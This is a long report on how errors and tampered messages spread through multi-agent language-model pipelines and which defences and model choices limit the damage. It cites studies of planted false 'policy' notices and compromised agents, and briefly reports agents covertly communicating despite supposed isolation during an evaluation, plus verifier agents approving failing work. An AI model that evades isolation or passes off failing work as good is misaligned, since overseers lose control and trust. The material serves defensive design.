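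In the model, a small error grows at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the network of connections, measures how densely the agents are linked. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, so the error spreads unless agents drop it more than four times as readily as they adopt it. But the criterion fails for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero. It predicts no growth there, yet an error can pass from one agent to the next, and the framework that reached 89% was a chain. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, and the company should not use it to declare a pipeline safe.

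The near-total spread was also partly due to the notice's placement in the agent's standing instructions, which models generally follow. In a second set of tests, a false claim was inserted into an ordinary message. When stated plainly, the claim almost never reached the final product, although in one setting it did so in 47% of runs. When presented as company policy, it reached the final product in at least 85% of runs in every framework but one. A weak model's honest mistake is usually closer to the plain claim, but it becomes more dangerous when the model writes with unearned authority, as language models often do.

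*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful numbers for the five-input example. It tests six kinds of workflow, each running on one of three Qwen models from Alibaba, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. A false fact lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received it through the shared input, and by about two to four points when only one agent did.

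An error in shared memory therefore seems to do several times as much damage as an error in a single summary. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the same false fact.

These figures allow a rough check on the assumption that a fifth of weak-model errors get through. Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, answered about 36% of questions correctly in the two workflows for which Yu and colleagues give its exact scores. A loss of two to four points from 36 means that an error given to one agent spoiled between one in 18 and one in nine of the answers that would otherwise have been right. If one in 12 of the weak model's errors got through, the company's payment work would fail about 6% of the time instead of 11.4%. The 11.4% figure is more realistic for errors that all the agents share. Question answering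 is very different from payment code, so the company should sample its own agents' inputs before relying on either figure.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread. For each agent, they measured how much a change in its input altered its output, then combined these measurements along the workflow. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with a correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler regression. They were only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect. In a related test, the method identified a disabled agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right only 43% of the time, because that agent may just be passing on another agent's mistake.

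Rahman and colleagues simulated a financial firm with seven specialist agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI. They ran each request with and without tampering and scored how much each agent's output changed. Their amplification factor is the total change across all agents divided by the change in the agents they tampered with. It averaged 3.91 when they tampered with one agent, and between 1.47 and 1.64 when the tampering involved several agents, shared information or a delayed trigger.

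This factor is always at least 1, because the total includes the agents that Rahman and colleagues tampered with, and it falls automatically as they tamper with more agents. Part of the score measures changes in wording, which varies between runs anyway, so some of the 3.91 may be ordinary variation. The tampering's success rate is easier to interpret. Lowering the risk agent's rating worked 88% of the time, about twice as often as altering a stock price or a destination account. The other agents treated the rating as evidence about whether to proceed, so it influenced more of their decisions. An agent that reports "low risk" or "tests passed" therefore needs more assurance than its short message would suggest.

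### Chains that correct errors

Passing work between models does not always make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents drawn from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split every answer into single claims and scored the claims from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

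Accuracy fell over the same steps, from 0.789 to 0.769. A later agent can reduce unsupported claims by leaving things out, and some of what it omits may be true. That would be reasonable in an encyclopedia article, but in a log summary the omitted claim could be the only warning about failed refunds. The chains also combined different models without treating one as strong and the others as weak, so they do not show whether a strong model can correct a weak one's errors.

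Kim and colleagues also found that teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The improvement was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers that other agents could easily check.

This helps explain why the reviewers in Xie and colleagues' frameworks did so badly. A reviewer can correct an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but it has little basis for correcting a false notice about a data source when that notice is its only evidence. The company's payment agent has the same problem if it sees only the summary, not the logs.

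### Typed outputs

The company's simplest defence is to have the cheap model fill in a form instead of writing a paragraph about the logs. The form would have fields for the number of failed refunds, the times of the first and last, and the identifiers of the log entries. A conventional program would reject any answer that did not fit the form. Engineers call such answers typed outputs, because each field accepts only one type of value.

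If Ariane's main computer had been able to distinguish a diagnostic message from a flight measurement, it would at least have detected that it had no valid data. For agents, a form also leaves little room for unwanted instructions, because a field for a number cannot contain a claim that company policy allows the agent to skip a test.

However, values that fit the form can still be wrong. For example, the cheap model can report 17 failed refunds when there were 71. The program therefore has to look up the entries and count them, just as the braking controller checks against its own sensor. If the program can do this reliably for every field, the company may not need a language model for the job.

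The form costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to design it and keep it up to date. It would also omit any new kind of fault that fits none of its fields, whereas a paragraph might have included it. The company could keep a free-text field for unusual events and send its contents to an engineer instead of the payment agent.

### Information-flow rules

A form limits what one agent may send, and information-flow rules limit what other agents may then do with it. The Biba model, a computer-security scheme from the 1970s, assigns an integrity level to every program and piece of data. In one version, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

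Under such a rule, everything the weak model writes would start as unverified. The payment agent could use an unverified summary to decide where to look, but any code it wrote based on that summary would also be unverified. The software would block the code's release until a test, a program or an engineer had confirmed the facts behind it. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful with summaries would not have the same effect. Jing and colleagues conclude from their survey that agents are safer when the system's structure enforces its boundaries.

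The drawback is that after a few exchanges, nearly everything in the project may depend on something unverified and so carry the label. People who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve, so the rule is practical only if confirming a fact takes little effort.

Xie and colleagues built a system that automates much of this work. It intercepts each message between agents, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and sends contradicted ones back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it either looks up the rest or marks them as uncertain and passes them on.

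| Setting | Runs whose final product was free of the planted error | Tokens per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2% | 7,365 | 41 s |
| Fastest | 89% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Strictest | 94% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Protection appears to use about three times as many tokens in the fastest setting and eight times as many in the strictest. The comparison is approximate because the figures without protection come from a separate test and the others count only runs that ended safely. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that blocks bad claims, so that the checks only produced warnings, just 3% of runs stayed clean, even though each used about 35,000 tokens.

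Rahman and colleagues' guard compares what each specialist agent's tools returned with what the agent then reported, and blocks the report if the two conflict. When one agent was compromised, the guard reduced successful tampering from 58% of attempts to 25%. It also raised token costs by 80% and cut the share of harmless requests that went through from 100% to 67%.

If a guard wrongly stopped a third of the company's 50 daily payment tasks, engineers would have to do about 16 of them by hand, at a cost of roughly $1,600 a day at $100 a task. Running all five inputs on the strong model would cost about $120 a day and, in the example, would prevent more failures than a guard that caught just over half of the harmful inputs. The company would also have to buy a larger plan, because this would add 250 strong-model calls a day and its whole quota is 200. Even so, treating a handful of inputs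 as critical can be cheaper than proving that they are not critical.

### Narrow credentials

Forms and labels do not help if a weak agent can reach the payment system directly. The agent that reads logs needs permission only to read logs. The payment agent may propose a change, but a separate program should release it after the tests have passed. Each agent should have its own key, which expires when the task ends. If agents share a key, each one has the permissions of all the others, and it is hard to tell which one did the damage.

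Narrow credentials use few tokens, but they take time to set up and interrupt work when an agent lacks a permission it legitimately needs and has to wait for someone to grant it. This makes it tempting to grant broad access once. Narrow credentials also don't prevent misleading text, since a log agent with no write access can still leave out the failed refunds.

### Assurance for the barrier itself

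The engineering rule that a partitioning mechanism takes the highest criticality level applies to all of these defences. The programs that check the forms, track the labels and issue the keys therefore each need as much testing as the payment code. Conventional programs can meet this requirement far more easily than a language model can.

Xie and colleagues' results show how much the choice of checker matters. On a small set of human-labelled claims, GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 20.5% of those that the evidence did not support. A much smaller model trained specifically to compare statements accepted 2.3%, and a larger version of it accepted none. A company that used its cheap general-purpose model to check weak agents' output before it reached critical work would be relying on the same kind of model whose failures it was trying to contain.

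Agents are also harder to isolate than ordinary programs because they sometimes look for gaps in a barrier while pursuing a goal. A faulty display program may overwrite memory, but only by accident. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate during a security evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A diagram showing no connection between two agents is therefore weak evidence that they are separated.

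The company can test its barriers with a method that Xie and colleagues used to track the spread of messages. It could put a meaningless code word in a log that only the cheap agent can read, let the agents work normally for a week, and then search the payment agent's inputs, the shared memory and the code for that word. If the word turns up, the company has found a channel it did not know about. If it does not, errors could still spread in paraphrase, so the company should also plant a false but harmless fact and check whether any agent acts on it.

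## Which steps in a chain of models need the strongest one

If the payment agent relies on the work of cheaper agents, the software company has to decide which of those agents to upgrade. It can ask where an error would reach customers, or where a stronger model would raise the success rate. The safety standards help answer the first question and experiments on agent teams help answer the second, but the two answers can be different steps.

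### Inherited criticality

Under the highest-level rule from the previous section, a step in a chain of agents takes the highest criticality level of anything that relies on its output without checking it. A simple step can therefore have a high level because of a much later step.

To find the levels, the company needs a map of who uses whose output. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, trained a model to write its plans in this form, as a graph of subtasks joined by arrows. An arrow from search to plan, for example, means that the planning step uses what the search found. The company starts at the end of the graph and works backwards:

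level of a step = the highest of its own level and the levels of all steps that use its output unchecked

Suppose the company wants to change how its payment system rounds refunds. One agent searches for the code that calculates refunds, another plans the change, and a third edits the code. One program then runs the tests, and another deploys the new version. A fourth agent writes the commit message. The criticality level of each step depends on the tests.

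| Step | Who uses its output | Level with no tests | Level with tests based on the plan | Level with tests based on the payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plan | High | High | Low |
| Plan | Edit, and sometimes the tests | High | High | Low |
| Edit | Deploy | High | Low | Low |
| Test | Deploy | No such step | High | High |
| Deploy | Customers | High | High | High |
| Commit message | Engineers | Low | Low | Low |

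Without tests, the high level needed for deployment applies to every earlier step, back to the search. If the search misses a second place where the system rounds refunds, the plan and the edit will miss it too, and some customers will get the wrong refund.

Tests based on the plan cover only the edit, which is the most impressive step in the chain. They would catch an edit that departs from the plan, but they would miss any place the plan missed, so the plan and the search keep their high level.

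An engineer could instead write the tests from the payment rules, such as "no refund may differ from the amount charged". These tests would catch the error wherever it began, and after a bad search the chain would only have to try again. The high criticality level would then apply to the tests, so no agent in the chain should be able to change them.

A test that misses some errors lowers the risk but may not justify a cheaper model. Suppose the weak model fails on 10% of edits and the strong one on 2%, as before, and a wrong edit costs $1,000 if it reaches customers. If the tests catch 90% of the wrong edits, the strong model still prevents an average of $8 of harm per task for an extra 49 cents. Ignoring the cost of redoing rejected work, the weak model would be cheaper overall only if the tests caught more than 99.4% of wrong edits.

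*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system with checks between subtasks. Each executor solves one narrow subtask without seeing the overall task, then passes its output to verifiers and to later executors. The system uses a small model, GPT-4o mini, for the executors because the subtasks are simple. We can expect fewer mistakes on simple subtasks, but on critical work the main reason to accept a small model would be that verifiers check its output.

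### A summary that limits the answer

Experiments also show that an early step can limit the accuracy of a much larger model after it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of models in which one condenses a long text and the other answers a question from the summary alone. On questions about synthetic patient records, enlarging the summarizing model from about 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by no more than 12%.

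The comparison favors the summarizer because it started out tiny, while the answering model was already large, and both models are old. But the summarizer's errors show why the early step matters. In 36% of them, the summary contained a wrong answer. In the other 64%, it left out the answer or details needed to find it, and a better answering model can only guess at what is missing.

Upgrading the early step can also add little computation. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters increased the computation per summary by only 1.3%, because the larger summarizer wrote much shorter summaries. A company that pays by the token would save less from the shorter summaries, because a larger model usually has a higher price per token and the long input makes up most of the bill.

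### Dividing the credit between two roles

Two upgrades are hard to compare when the value of each depends on the other. A better planner may be useless if the executor cannot follow its plans. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

They tested teams in which a planner writes a list of steps and an executor carries them out with tools. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, they tried every combination of the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models in the two roles.

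| | Small executor | Larger executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Small planner** | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| **Larger planner** | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The two upgrades can happen in either order. A role's Shapley value is the average of what its upgrade adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

- planner: ½ × (20.0 − 28.7) + ½ × (57.3 − 60.0) = −5.7 points
- executor: ½ × (60.0 − 28.7) + ½ × (57.3 − 20.0) = +34.3 points

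The values add up to 28.6 points, the total gain from upgrading both roles. On this task, upgrading the executor produced all of the gain, and the larger planner slightly reduced performance.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the calculation on four other benchmarks. They used pairs of open-weight models and one pair accessed through APIs, MiniMax-M2.7 and the stronger GLM-5.1. The table shows how many points each upgrade added.

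| Benchmark | Task | Open-weight planner | Open-weight executor | GLM-5.1 as planner | GLM-5.1 as executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Use a medical records system | +29.0 | +3.0 | +11.7 | +5.0 |
| SWEBench-Lite | Fix bugs in software | +20.0 | −0.5 | +25.3 | +22.6 |
| MCP-Atlas | Choose and use varied tools | −1.5 | +12.6 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Solve olympiad problems | −3.1 | +28.1 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
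| FinanceBench | Answer questions on company reports | −5.7 | +34.3 | 0.0 | +6.0 |

The role that matters most varies by task. It is the planner for medical records and the executor for mathematics and finance. Several of the gains from GLM-5.1 are too small to distinguish from chance because the scores are uncertain by two or three points.

A model's general ranking was also a poor guide to how well it would do in a particular role. On SWEBench-Lite, GLM-5.1 fixed 68% of the bugs when it carried out its own plans. It fixed 72% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, but only 32% with plans from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most expensive models in the study. Opus was not a weak model for the task, since it fixed 66% when working from its own plans. The company should therefore test a planner with the executor that will use its plans.

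### When the planner sets the limit

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a weak planner usually did more damage than a weak executor. They gave planner-executor teams 84 office-like tasks in banking, messaging, travel and workspace software, and ran each test five times. For three pairs of models, they reported all four combinations of planner and executor, so the same Shapley calculation is possible.

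| Weaker and stronger model | Both weaker | Stronger executor only | Stronger planner only | Both stronger | Planner's value | Executor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 48.7% | 71.8% | 70.2% | +17.8 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 33.8% | 40.8% | 64.4% | +20.9 | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 79.0% | −0.2 | +3.0 |

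With OpenAI's models, a stronger executor lowered the score when the planner was weak. With Google's, a stronger executor added four points under the weak planner but nearly 24 under the strong one. The Shapley value of 13.9 is the average of those two gains, so it overstates what a company with a weak planner would gain. The two DeepSeek models performed almost equally well in either role.

The planner's advantage may come partly from having a record of earlier steps. A team with GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor scored 70% when neither agent had such a record. It scored 87% when only the planner had one, and giving the executor one as well brought no further gain.

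Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found something similar on 165 GAIA questions, which often require web searches, code or file reading. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters planned the work and delegated it to three specialist subagents. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They tested the orchestrator with and without having it write out its reasoning before acting.

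| Subagent size (parameters) | Score without orchestrator reasoning | Score with orchestrator reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

When the orchestrator used reasoning, making the subagents almost 19 times larger led to only one more correct answer. One likely cause is that the subagents had less work, since reasoning cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1 across five benchmarks. The subagents still mattered, because removing the web searcher lowered the GAIA score from 23.0% to 13.3%.

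Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity drives performance, but their evidence is much stronger for reasoning than for size. A 32-billion-parameter orchestrator brought only moderate gains. When every agent used reasoning, it scored 21.2%, slightly below the 24.8% that an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored with the same subagents. A company with a similar setup should probably try a higher reasoning setting for its orchestrator before buying a larger model.

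### Evidence for the executor, and its weaknesses

Two other studies do not compare strong models with weak ones, though their results appear to support using the strongest model as the executor. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigned three compact models to the roles of planner, executor and verifier in all 27 possible ways and ran each team on 25 tasks. The models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Only the planner and the verifier could read the full requirements, only the executor could change the files, and the verifier gave the final verdict.

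Teams with Haiku as executor passed about three percentage points more tasks than the others, and GPT-5.4 Mini did best as verifier. The choice of planner made no clear difference, possibly because the executor used little of the planner's information. In a related measurement, only about a fifth of the important terms in the planner's messages appeared in the executor's work. The executor may have used more of the information than this suggests, because it can use a fact without repeating it.

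The ranking of the 27 teams changed greatly when the researchers generated new versions of the tasks. One mixed team passed 20 of 75 runs (26.7%), while an all-Anthropic team that cost almost twice as much passed 17 of 75 (22.7%). With a difference of only three passes, there is stronger evidence that the mixed team saves money than that it performs better.

The verifiers also approved 49% of the work that failed the benchmark's automatic checks. With a verifier like that in the refund example, the edit, the plan and the search would still need the high criticality level.

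*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic. Every role used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and differed only in its instructions. The researchers used software to improve those instructions, with the same total number of model calls for the single agent as for the team. They then tested both on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

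| What the software improved | Tasks completed, of 134 | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single agent) | 88 | 18.7 |
| The single agent's instructions | 101 | 18.0 |
| All three roles in the team | 103 | 32.2 |
| Only the team's planner | 97 | 29.8 |
| Only the team's executor | 98 | 16.7 |
| Only the team's critic | 101 | 22.3 |

Dylan and colleagues attribute all of the value to the executor because the single agent, which is just an executor, did almost as well as the team, and because the planner's and critic's instructions ended up blank when the software revised the instructions for all three roles. But improving only the critic's instructions led to three more completed tasks than improving only the executor's. The results for the three roles are too close to rank. And because every role ran on the same model, the study can't show where a stronger model would help.

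It does raise the more basic question of whether the extra roles are worth having. The full team used 1.8 times as many calls as the single agent and completed two more tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. On TeamBench, teams scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent on the tasks where that agent did worst, but lower on tasks it already handled fairly well.

Kim and colleagues found a similar split in the comparison of team designs described in the previous section. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different sources at the same time, every kind of team improved on the single agent's score by 57% to 81%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The teams gave separate agents jobs such as checking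 an inventory that all of them could already see. If the company can drop a step like that, it also removes a place where a weak model's error can enter.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what a "planner" does. The planners in Dong and colleagues' tests and the orchestrators in Żywot and colleagues' could look at the results so far and decide what to do next. In Jiang and colleagues' teams, the planner wrote a short plan at the start, and the executor, which read about 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, then dealt with whatever the tools returned. The stronger model helped most in the role that made most of the decisions.

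Which step needs the strongest model also varies by task. Questions in MedAgentBench often depend on choosing the right request to send to the records system, so a good plan nearly determines the answer. In FinanceBench, even with a good plan, the executor still has to find the right figures in long documents.

These explanations do not fit the software results. In SWEBench-Lite the executor also edits and tests over many steps, yet with one pair of open-weight models, upgrading the executor gained nothing, while upgrading the planner gained 20 points. With a second open-weight pair, upgrading the planner gained 12.8 points and upgrading the executor gained 5.0. With MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1, both upgrades helped about equally. This is awkward for the software company, because fixing bugs is the task most like its own.

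The company would do better to test its own chain. With two models to choose from, there are four combinations to test for two roles, eight for the search, plan and edit agents in the refund example, and more than a thousand for ten agents. It should therefore test only the few roles it is seriously considering upgrading. Jiang and colleagues found that the results of such tests carry over to new tasks of the same kind. They chose the best team on half of each benchmark and tried it on the other half. Their choice matched the best team overall on four benchmarks and came second on the fifth.

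If the results are close, cost may decide the choice. The executor typically cost about six times as much per task as the planner, so the company can often get a much better planner for the price of a slightly better executor. It could also use the strong model only to check the plan. On MCP-Atlas, a team in which GPT-5.4 reviewed GLM-5.1's plans scored 83.8% at 3.9 cents a task. The best team without a reviewer, which had GPT-5.4 write the plans, scored 80.4% at 4.2 cents. When GPT-5.4 planned and GLM-5.1 reviewed, the score fell to 75.3%.

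### Higher scores and less harm

All of these studies measure average success, and most count every failed task equally. They can show where a stronger model raises the score, but a step with little effect on the score can still be where the worst failures get through.

Suppose the company adds an agent that reads the test results and decides whether to release the new version. Over 1,000 payment changes, a stronger planner would prevent 60 failures. The tests would have caught all of them, and each would have cost $10 to redo. A stronger release agent would prevent only five failures, but each would have released a wrong charge and cost $1,000.

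| Upgrade | Gain in success rate | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 6 percentage points | $600 |
| Release agent | 0.5 percentage points | $5,000 |

If the company relied on an experiment that measured success, it would upgrade the planner, even though upgrading the release agent would prevent more than eight times as much loss. It could put average losses into the Shapley formula in place of success rates, but it would then need far more data, because the expensive failures are rare and a short trial could easily contain none.

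The dependency graph does not have this problem, since it shows before anything has gone wrong that deployment relies on the release agent. The company should use the graph to decide which steps need the most assurance, and use measured success rates to choose models for the rest. A critical step does not always need the strongest model. If a conventional program releases the change once the tests have passed, as the previous section recommended, the company does not need a release agent.

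## Using several weaker models for one critical task

So far, each step in the payment chain has had one model, but the software company could give a critical step to two cheap models and accept the result only when they agree. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, two components built to lower safety levels can together meet a higher one if they are independent. According to exida, a company that certifies safety systems, independence requires freedom from interference and the absence of any single cause that could make both components fail and so violate the safety goal.

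### Decomposition in ISO 26262

The rule is called ASIL decomposition, and it appears in Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the full name of ISO 26262. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues (2013), in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, describe it as addition. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. If a hazard can arise only when two independent components both fail, their numbers have to add up to at least the number of the original level. These pairs meet it exactly:

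| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) and A(D), B(D) and B(D), or D(D) and QM(D) |
| C | B(C) and A(C), or C(C) and QM(C) |
| B | A(B) and A(B), or B(B) and QM(B) |
| A | A(A) and QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level, so developers build a B(D) component to level B for a safety goal at level D. The label includes the original level because some of the work stays at D. Engineers follow the level D rules when they put the two components together and test the combination. The targets for random hardware failures also stay at D, as Favaro and Piovesan point out. When engineers analyze dependent failures, they look for anything that could defeat both components and so violate the original goal. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019), both components go back to the original level if they turn out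 not to be independent enough.

Favaro and Piovesan compare ways to keep a motor from starting by mistake while the car is moving fast. In one design, the main processor runs the full application, and a separate safety element cuts off the motor's driver circuit whenever the car exceeds a set speed. If the safety element is rated D(D), the main processor and all its software can be QM(D). The safety element can be a one-time programmable chip with no operating system, which costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. Two B(D) processors running separately written software would also be allowed, but Favaro and Piovesan call that option "prohibitively expensive".

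### Why levels cannot be multiplied

Levels are not failure probabilities and can't be multiplied as if they were, even though adding levels looks like adding exponents. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition*, an online guide that applies the rule to AI, multiplies them anyway. It justifies splitting D into two Bs by multiplying one failure in 10,000 by one in 10,000 to get one in 100 million, its target for D. But its table lists level B as one in 10 million, so the product should be one in 100 trillion.

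Level A shows the problem more clearly. The guide gives A a one-in-a-million chance of failure, so two A components would fail together once in a trillion times, far less often than its target for D. But two A components are not enough even for C, because 1 + 1 is less than 3. The guide lists that pair as valid for C, but it is invalid according to the table of combinations in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018). The guide's other five pairs agree with the standard, but its description of a braking system as "B(B) = D equivalent" misuses the notation. B(B) means a level B component that serves a level B goal.

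A level sets how rigorously developers must work, because software failure rates are hard to predict. The addition rule is a convention for dividing that work between two components and wasn't derived from failure data. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, published before ISO 26262, criticized standards for presenting such rules "without any justification".

The guide's practical advice is better than its arithmetic. It warns that two AI models may have learned the same biases or may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs, and it recommends including fixed rules or people in the design.

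Engineers also make mistakes when they apply decomposition to cars. Parker and colleagues blame many of these mistakes on the standard's lack of examples and clarity, and Azevedo and colleagues found that practitioners interpret the rule in different ways. Favaro and Piovesan warn that adding a safety mechanism does not lower any level by itself. They also reject the belief that splitting software is cheaper than splitting hardware. Two programs on one processor share its memory, its arithmetic unit and usually its operating system, and a fault in any of these could cause both programs to fail.

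A pair of levels that is high enough for one hazard may be too low for another. In Parker and colleagues' braking system, the rear wheels can lose their brakes if two batteries fail together. That hazard is at level C, so levels B and A, which add up to 3, would be enough for the batteries. But the same two failures contribute to losing all the brakes, which is at level D, so the pair has to add up to 4.

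The savings can be small. On Azevedo and colleagues' rough cost scale, a B component costs 20 units and a D component costs 50. Using two Bs instead of one D therefore saves 10 units, minus the cost of proving that the two are independent.

### Two weak models that check each other

Failure rates, unlike levels, can be multiplied if the failures are independent. The company's weak model fails on 10% of tasks and its strong model on 2%. Suppose two different weak models both do the same payment task, and someone catches the mistake whenever their answers differ. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of tasks, half the strong model's rate, at 2 cents a task instead of 50.

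To see what happens when the errors are related, let E₁ be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the failure rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the chance that they fail together. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

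P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models each fail 10% of the time and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. This equals the strong model's 2% failure rate when ρ = 0.01 / 0.09, or about 0.11.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Share of one model's mistakes that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 90% |
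| 0.11 | 2.0% | 16.0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 54% |

Settling the disagreements also costs money. If an engineer who never makes a mistake charges $100 to settle each one, independent models would need $18 of engineering per task. Adding the 1% of undetected failures at $1,000 each brings the total to about $28, compared with $20.50 for the strong model. The strong model could settle the disagreements much more cheaply, but if it got 2% of them wrong, the weak pair would lose its advantage at a correlation of only about 0.07. Tasks on which two models disagree are also likely to be harder than average, so the strong model would probably fail on more than 2% of them.

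The example also assumes that two correct answers look the same. Two correct fixes for a refund bug may share almost no code, so the company would have to compare what the programs do.

### Programs written by different people

Engineers had the same hope for human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to one specification, and the system takes the majority result. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. If the railway's two programs disagreed, the signals turned red.

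Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

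Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some cases eight failed together. With independent failures at the measured rates, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been below one in ten billion.

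Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar. Separate teams can therefore still make the same mistakes. Identical copies are even more likely to fail together, as happened on Ariane 501, where the reserve guidance unit failed just before the active one.

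Most of the programmers were students with only a few months' work experience, and professionals might have made different mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that the experiment tested one aspect of the method, the assumption that versions fail independently. Several versions can still be more reliable than one, but nobody can calculate how much more by multiplying their failure rates.

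Some earlier experiments had found shared errors, but their designs did not allow a proper test of independence. Two others assumed independence and counted an answer as correct whenever both versions agreed, which hides wrong answers that both versions share. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates the most critical systems need.

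Cost was another obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because AI has made code so cheap.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Measured error correlations between language models are well above the company's limit of 0.11. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether simple claims were true. After they adjusted for some models' habit of answering yes, the average correlation between two models' errors on false claims was 0.25. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a higher average, 0.39, among nine models from seven families that had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The company's weak models would fail together on 3.3% of payment tasks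 at a correlation of 0.25, and on 4.5% at 0.39.

Both figures have limitations. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and those people were divided on some items. Neither study tested payment code or anything like it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest figure, an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This figure can't be used in the formula above, because it measures each error as the distance between a forecast and what happened. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

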